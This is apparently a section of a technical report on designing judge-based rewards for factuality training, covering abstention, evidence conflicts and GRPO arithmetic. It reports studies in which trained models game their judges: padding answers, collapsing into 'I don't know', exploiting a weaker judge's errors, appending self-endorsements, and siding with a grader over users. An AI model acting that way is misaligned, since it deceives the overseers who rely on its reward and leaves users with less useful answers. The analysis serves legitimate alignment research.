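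Some training runs already have another reward to fall back on. In *VICT* (2026), a verifier adjusts an existing advantage, and when its evidence is missing or ambiguous, the original advantage is left unchanged. But the fallback has to be sound. *JURY-RL* (2026) analyses what happens if the majority answer earns the reward whenever verification is inconclusive. The algorithm then penalizes the remaining dissenting answers more heavily as the majority grows. If seven of eight answers say "Olsen", the one that says "Novak" gets an advantage of −2.65.

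### What leaving answers out costs

Judges abstain most on contested and recent matters, so leaving out those answers shifts the generator's training away from these topics. If recent changes of office make up 10% of the training questions, and the judge abstains on 60% of the answers to them and 10% of all others, these questions supply less than 5% of the scored answers. They are also more likely to lack either an accepted or a rejected answer for comparison. If half the answers are right and abstentions fall at random, a group of eight answers to the same question contains both kinds 98% of the time at a 10% abstention rate, but only 68% of the time at a 60% rate.

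The generator then keeps whatever it had learned about those offices before training. It may still start answering the contested questions the way it learned to answer the settled ones, such as by stating a name without a date.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) acknowledges a similar drawback in a filter that drops the answers on which several judges disagree most. The filter could remove cases where a single judge correctly spots a safety problem that the others miss. Developers face the same choice with answers that hit the length limit. According to Gupta and Joshi, penalising them adds noise to the reward, while leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. A developer who leaves abstentions out should at least record how many there are on each topic, because the average training reward won't show the gap.

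### Search, a stronger judge or a person

An abstention can also pass the question to something better able to settle it. If the judge's knowledge may be out of date, a further search should come before a stronger model, because a stronger model trained on text of the same age will probably also output Olsen. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues more generally that if a decisive fact is missing from both the prompt and the judge's memory, the judge has to find it.

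A developer can train the judge to decide when to look further, but the reward for abstaining must suit the task. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains judges of agents that operate a computer through its screen. It rewards correct verdicts more when the judge reached them without extra checks, penalizes wrong verdicts more when the judge skipped those checks, and gives the lowest reward for reaching no verdict. That suits a judge that can usually settle the matter by checking again. On contested facts it would encourage guessing, because Chow's rule works only if an abstention is penalized less than an error.

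A stronger judge helps when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a small reward model to compare answers and passed the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on RewardBench, a test of reward models:

| Pairs passed on | Accuracy | Accuracy with the same number chosen at random | Time |
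|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.3% | – | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| all | 92.3% | – | 1,113 s |

Passing on fewer than half the pairs gained most of the available accuracy in about half the time. A model trained this way benefited less. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 28.1% when no comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1 to 29.8% when 18.3% did. Xu and colleagues pass a pair on only when the judge's doubt comes from unfamiliar material, because a better judge can reduce that doubt but not doubt that reflects real differences in human preference.

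At training scale, even a modest abstention rate creates a lot of work. A training run as long as R1-Zero's produces about 5.3 million answers, so a judge that abstains on 20% of them makes about 1.1 million referrals. DeepSeek-R1 handled 200 requests a minute for Xu and colleagues, and at that rate the referrals would take almost four days. People spending two minutes on each referral would need about 35,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

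People have less work to do if the developer refers questions to them instead of individual answers. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, so a person who looks up who is mayor can settle all 16 at once. Referring 20% of the questions would take about 2,200 hours, and less if questions recur during the run. Training can continue in the meantime, because the developer can set a question aside and return it to the pool once somebody has settled it. The developer should refer the questions on which good sources still disagree after a search, since neither a longer search nor a stronger model is likely to settle those.

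### What if the judge abstains on the wrong cases?

Abstention is of little use if the judge is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges are significantly overconfident, like the question-answering models described earlier. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a judge that is cheap to run has to detect gaps in its own knowledge in order to flag cases where it needs help.

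Thresholds set from measured errors answer part of this objection. They only require the judge to be right more often when its confidence is higher, so a judge that reports 90% confidence doesn't have to be right 90% of the time. If confidence predicts accuracy poorly, the method accepts fewer verdicts instead of letting more errors through.

But the guarantee covers only the average error, so the developer has to set both the thresholds and the corrections to stated confidence separately for each kind of question. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies whether a correction fitted on one task carries over to another. If a question is about a fact that changes, the judge should search no matter how confident it is.

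Training makes it harder to keep the judge calibrated. Badshah and colleagues say calibration must be redone whenever the model being graded changes, and training changes that model at every step. Jung and colleagues found that their thresholds still held for answers from models they hadn't calibrated on, but none of those models had been trained to score well with the judge. Labelling 500 fresh answers every 400 steps of a run as long as R1-Zero's would take 13,000 labels, far fewer than the million referrals.

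Those labels should include a random sample of the answers on which the judge was confident. If people check only the abstentions, nobody will review the confident verdict that marked "Novak" wrong.

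## Work out and check what each policy teaches the generator

A conflict policy is the full rule a judge uses to turn its belief and the evidence into a score, including when the evidence doesn't address the claim or the judge is unsure. A developer can work out much of what a policy will teach before any training by listing the situations a claim can be in and the score it would earn in each. The table does this for four policies. Under one, the judge goes by its own belief alone. Under two others, it goes by the evidence, but one fails claims the evidence doesn't address and the other passes them. Under the last, the judge weighs its belief against the evidence with the odds rule and uses the resulting probability as the score.

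Where a cell has two figures, the judge gives the higher one if it was 80% sure the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the lower one if it was 80% sure the claim is false. The evidence is right 90% of the time when it supports or contradicts a claim, and it is silent equally often on true and false claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Belief alone | Evidence, silence fails | Evidence, silence passes | Weighing |
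|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | supports | 1 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 or 0.69 |
| True | contradicts | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 or 0.03 |
| True | silent | 1 or 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 or 0.20 |
| False | supports | 1 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 or 0.69 |
| False | contradicts | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 or 0.03 |
| False | silent | 1 or 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 or 0.20 |

The bottom three rows repeat the top three, because the judge is never told whether a claim is true. Truth affects the reward only through how often each row occurs. Retrieved evidence usually supports true claims more often than false ones, and a good judge usually believes them more often. A policy teaches errors on the kinds of question where this isn't the case.

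The mayor question is one of them. As the first section showed, a judge that relies on its own belief teaches the generator the outdated answer "Olsen", while one that relies on a page naming Pereira teaches it to write whatever the pages contain.

The pages don't mention Novak's birthplace, so its score depends on the rule for silence. If the judge fails claims that the pages don't mention, the real birthplace scores 0, the same as an invented one, and the generator learns to leave out true but obscure facts. If the judge passes them, an invented birthplace scores 1, the same as the real one. Training then removes errors on well-documented topics, and the remaining errors are mostly on topics with thin evidence.

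Weighing reduces all these distortions, but by how much depends on the sources. The group of eight answers from the first section has five for Novak, two for Olsen and one for Pereira. We assume ten possible wrong names. If the false page is the only evidence, weighing gives the lone "Pereira" an advantage of +2.41, only slightly less than the +2.65 it gets from a judge that simply follows the page. If the judge also has the election authority's register, each "Novak" gets +0.77 and both wrong names get −1.2 or lower.

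When scores are probabilities, standard GRPO can also exaggerate small differences between them. It divides by the group's standard deviation, so four answers at 0.80 and four at 0.78 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 1 and 0. A developer who trains on weighed scores should use a variant that skips this division, or leave out groups whose scores hardly differ.

### Two calculations with partial coverage

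Suppose the generator could add a claim that is 95% likely to be true, on a subject so obscure that the search covers 40% of such claims. If silence fails, the claim earns a point only when it is true and the evidence covers it, so its expected score is at most

0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38

It will usually be lower, because verifiers also miss support that is in the pages, as Amatya and colleagues found in their audit. A claim with a 50% chance of being true, on a subject with 90% coverage, has an expected score of 0.50 × 0.90, or 0.45. This reward therefore gives a higher expected score to a guess about somebody famous than to a near-certain fact about somebody obscure.

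Whether the generator gains by including a claim depends on how the reward combines the verdicts. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, adding a claim raises the expected share only if its chance of being supported is higher than the current share. If seven of an answer's ten claims are supported, the share is 0.70, and adding the obscure claim lowers the expected share to 0.67. Under weighing, the claim would have an expected score of 0.95 and would raise the expected average to 0.72, provided that the judge is calibrated and knows as much about the subject as the generator.

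Now suppose the judge passes claims that the evidence doesn't address, but fails the whole answer if the evidence contradicts any claim. With full coverage, the evidence contradicts every false claim, so adding a guess that has a 50% chance of being false halves the answer's chance of passing. With 5% coverage, the evidence contradicts such a guess only 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%, of the time. The generator could then add 27 of these guesses, about half of them false, and still reduce the answer's chance of passing by less than one guess does with full coverage.

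Under this reward, including a claim never raises the generator's chance of passing. Even the claim that is 95% likely to be true lowers that chance by 2%, because it is false 5% of the time and the evidence covers it 40% of the time. An answer that asserts nothing always passes. In theory, then, the generator should assert less and less unless something other than the reward prevents it.

### Fewer claims and more refusals

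Chen and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a reward of this kind, the binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, the model made 30.0 claims per biography, 8.8 of them correct. Afterwards it made 13.6, 8.6 of them correct. The number of correct claims hardly fell, while the number of other claims dropped from 21.2 to 5.0.

On short factual questions, the model learned to say "I don't know". The reward gives that reply 1, the same as a correct answer. These are the shares of all questions on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with some of them worked out from the published rates:

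| Test | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

After training, the model gave about two fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per hundred PopQA questions. Training hadn't erased the correct answers, since the model scored 20.6% when prompted to make its best guess, compared with 20.2% before training.

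The biographies also give some evidence on whether the generator moves its errors to claims that the pages don't cover. The evaluation counted a claim as an error if the retrieved passages didn't support it. That included claims the passages didn't mention, which had passed in training. If the generator had moved its errors to uncovered details of the same people's lives, the error count would have stayed high, but it fell. Errors also fell on WildHallucination, a test that emphasises rare subjects, from 47.6% to 29.2% of claims.

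But every prompt in this training came with at least three pages, so the effect at 5% coverage is still unknown. The evaluation also counted true but obscure claims as errors, so some of the 16 claims that disappeared from each biography may have been true.

### What keeps the generator from refusing everything

The penalty for drifting from the starting model explains why the refusals fell mostly on questions the model would have got wrong. For a reward r and a penalty coefficient β, the best possible compromise between the two is a generator that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

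(starting probability) × exp(r / β)

Training raises the probability of every answer that scores 1 by the same factor, relative to answers that score 0. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for this model, which makes the factor so large that answers scoring 0 would almost disappear. Correct answers and refusals would keep the ratio they had before training.

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, wrongly 38% of the time and refuses 2% of the time. After ideal training, it would be correct 97% of the time and refuse 3% of the time. If it instead starts at 2% correct, 90% wrong and 8% refusals, it would end up refusing 80% of the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal but pushes in the same direction, because GRPO gives every answer that scores 1 the same advantage within its group.

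When Chen and colleagues varied β, a value of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented this. Yet 0.001 was enough in their main run with the 8-billion-parameter model. It may have helped that they stopped a run if its score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Since the right value is hard to know in advance, a developer should track answer length and usefulness during the run.

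Another option is to reward a refusal less than a correct answer. KnowRL, one of five methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the generator is right with probability p, a guess scores 2p − (1 − p) on average, which exceeds the 1 for refusing when p is above two-thirds. Even with these rewards, the runs that used the published code's learning rate, or skipped the preparatory training on example answers, collapsed into refusals.

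### Averaging over claims rewards padding

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward, which fails claims that the evidence doesn't address. The average error rate on long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, close to the 37.5% reached with the binary reward. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests over a fixed competitor's, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward, it was 53.9.

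The VeriScore-trained model had learned to add correct but irrelevant information and to make trivially true general statements. The rule for averages predicts this, because well-known generalities are the most likely to be supported and so raise the share of supported claims.

A variant that looked only for conflicts helps separate the effect of passing claims that the evidence doesn't address from the effect of averaging across claims. Its reward was the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, so unaddressed claims passed, as in the binary reward. Irrelevant search results do no harm under this variant, since every answer then gets the same score. The model still exploited this reward by adding correct statements that had little to do with the request, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

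If the evidence contradicts three of an answer's ten claims, the share of uncontradicted claims is 0.70. Adding ten harmless claims raises it to 0.85. The binary reward gives the answer 0 with or without the padding. The two rewards have the same treatment for claims the evidence doesn't address, so their different results most likely come from how they combine the verdicts.

A reward can also pay for relevance directly. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that has up to three parts:

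supported / (total + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's)

The first part measures precision, the second detail and the third relevance, and λ and μ set their weights. Tests on six sets of questions gave these averages:

| The reward includes | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
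| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest preference rate with the judge. Adding relevance to the reward lowered precision by less than two points compared with rewarding precision alone, and raised the preference rate above 50%. Although this reward fails claims that the evidence doesn't address, the answers didn't get shorter, because the generator still produced enough well-documented claims.

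In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The model replaced an obscure subject with a well-covered one, as the first calculation predicts. This is a single example, and nobody has counted how often such substitutions happen.

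### Do the improvements hold up?

Other researchers got much weaker results from the same rewards. For *Only Say What You Know*, they trained four models with the binary reward and with VeriScore, as comparisons for their own method. They scored the results with a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims:

| Model | Before training | Binary reward | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|
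| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

The different measure doesn't explain the flat result for Qwen3-8B. If 20 supported claims count as a complete biography, the average claim counts that Chen and colleagues reported imply a rise from about 35 to 51 on this measure. In *Only Say What You Know*, the same model's score on biographies went from 39.9 to 40.1. A developer shouldn't count on the published improvement without a trial run, though the flat result doesn't refute it, because the training prompts were different and researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own.

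Amatya and colleagues tested five other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, and none produced a substantial gain on their common benchmark. Apart from an artefact of very short answers, the only significant gain was 1.7 points on biographies, after they removed irrelevant claims. The artefact came from FAITH, a method designed for short questions with stored answers. Its reward accepts any reply that appears within the stored answer, which favours single words. When asked for a biography, the trained model had the highest precision of all the models, but its answers were about one sentence long and averaged 0.4 supported claims, down from 12.0 before training.

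FactGRPO, their version of the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, gave higher scores to biographies with more filler, meaning claims that are true but don't address the question. This doesn't show that the reward caused the filler, because about 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained some, which is at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for all the methods that wrote at length. FactGRPO did lose 18 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and FAITH lost about 25.

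The training budgets were also much smaller than in the original papers. For FactGRPO, Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The original study's 23-point improvement and this near-zero result could therefore both be accurate. Each method was also trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Their most useful check, which is easy to repeat, was to score every model's answers with every method's reward. Under the reward from one method, FLAME, the untrained model's answers scored higher than those of the model trained with it. A developer who finds this knows that the training failed to improve even what the reward measures.

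### Training on what a model already believes

The experiments provide less evidence about a judge that relies on its own beliefs. Chen and colleagues trained one model on the ratings of a judge without retrieval, and the error rate on long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. This is only a rough test of the policy in the table, because the judge rated general quality from 0 to 10 and hardly considered facts. In one example, correcting a factual error raised its rating by just 0.1. The judge in the table does check facts, using its memory.

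A closer case is a reward that uses stored knowledge instead of searches during training. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each question from the starting model, checked their claims against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and kept the supported claims as a checklist. They also trained a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true. During training, the generator earned points for covering the checklist and for making claims the small model rated as true. Scoring an answer took about two seconds, compared with eleven for VeriScore.

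These are results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Precision and recall come from a test based on Wikipedia articles, where recall is the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32. The preference rates come from a second test, LongFact:

| Reward for facts | Precision | Recall | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Truth estimates only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
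| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

When trained with truth estimates alone, the generator made fewer errors but left out many facts it could have stated correctly. The checklist offset this by rewarding the generator for the facts it included. The preference rates overstate the improvement because the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions and was easy to beat.

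Li and colleagues concede that tying the generator to the starting model's knowledge could reinforce that model's mistakes, and they rely on the Wikipedia check to correct them. For the mayor question, that check works only if the copy of Wikipedia is newer than the election. If both the starting model and the copy name Olsen, the checklist rewards "Olsen" for the entire run. The checklist and the small model's training data both exclude claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted. When the generator makes such a claim, the score depends on how the small model extrapolates.

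### A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model

The table treats a judge's errors as fixed, but a generator learns which errors raise its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this with medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer, and a judge decided which criteria the answer met. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models that took no part in the training checked the verdicts.

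Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly accepted were rejected by all three frontier models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The weaker judge's mistakes therefore became more common as the generator learned to produce answers that triggered them. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or crediting an answer with something it never stated.

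GPT-OSS-120B didn't solve the whole problem. On medical questions, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness and fell by 0.85 for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. The evidence that this imbalance explains the results is correlational, but the explanation fits the earlier results, in which the generator also lost whatever the reward left out.

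The training reward doesn't reveal this. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising until training ended, even after the frontier models' scores had peaked. A measure that needs no judge did track those scores. The researchers collected the generator's answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable it would find the same answers without the rubric. When that probability stopped catching up with the probability given the rubric, training had usually stopped helping.

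A judge that scores higher on a benchmark of human preferences can still train a worse model. Liu and Wang compared two rubric judges that choose between pairs of answers. Averaged over eleven tests, Rubric-ARM-8B agreed with the preference labels 66.3% of the time and Rubric-RM-8B 63.9%. Liu and Wang also used each judge to train the same 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The model's average score rose from 53.9 to 55.1 with Rubric-RM-8B but fell to 51.8 with Rubric-ARM-8B.

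The model trained with Rubric-ARM learned to endorse its own answers, and the judge in effect accepted those endorsements as evidence. Of the model's 541 answers on a test of following precise instructions, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these included an explicit claim to have met the requirements. Before training, only 10 answers ended this way, and 1 included such a claim. The model's accuracy on the strictest version of the test fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

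Rubric-ARM was the better of the two judges when Liu and Wang used it offline, to pick the best and worst of eight existing answers as training examples. A generator trained this way can't keep trying new answers on the judge, which probably explains the difference. A benchmark of fixed answers doesn't test the judge against repeated new attempts either, so a high score doesn't show how well the judge will work in GRPO.

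Training may also teach a generator to aim for whatever it believes the grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues tested this by training a model on invented documents that changed what it believed about its grader. If a model switches to a coding style after learning that the grader prefers it, the model may be assuming that users prefer it too. The researchers therefore taught the model that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and the later versions sided with the grader more often.

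If this extends to facts, a generator could learn that its judge's knowledge ends before the election and so answer "Olsen", even to a question that never appeared in training. The same method could test for this, using documents that say the grader accepts the name found in old texts while users want the current mayor.

### What no experiment has tested

The training runs cover only part of the table. The biography results bear on true and false claims in general, but the evaluations behind them can't distinguish a true claim that the evidence doesn't cover from a false one. So these results don't show how many obscure true claims a generator drops when the judge fails claims the evidence doesn't mention, or how many invented claims it keeps when the judge passes them and coverage is very thin.

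None of these studies trained a generator on evidence that was deliberately false or out of date and then checked whether it learned the false answers. They therefore don't directly test either rule for silence in the rows where the evidence supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. The studies of planted text and swapped references show that judges give wrong verdicts in those situations, and Egashira and colleagues showed that systematically accepting wrong answers can ruin a training run. It is reasonable to infer that the judges' wrong verdicts could do the same.

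Nobody has used a judge that goes by its own outdated beliefs and tracked what the generator then says about facts that have changed. No row of the table has training results for weighing.

One set of questions with known answers could fill most of these gaps. A developer would save pages for 300 questions, then leave the pages intact for 100 questions, change the answer in them for another 100, and delete every mention of the answer for the last 100. The generator will write both true and false answers, so the three conditions produce all six rows. Half the questions should concern facts that have changed since the judge's training data ended. The developer would then train a small generator under each policy and test it on new questions prepared in the same way. With 100 test questions per condition, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, small enough to detect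 the larger distortions.

A check that uses less compute is to score the generator's existing answers to these questions under each policy, without any training, and compare the average advantage of the true answers with that of the false ones. If the false answers have the higher average in some condition, the first training step will push the generator toward false answers in that condition. The check can't show which of the judge's mistakes the generator will learn to exploit later, so a policy that passes still needs a short training run, with people checking a sample of the answers.
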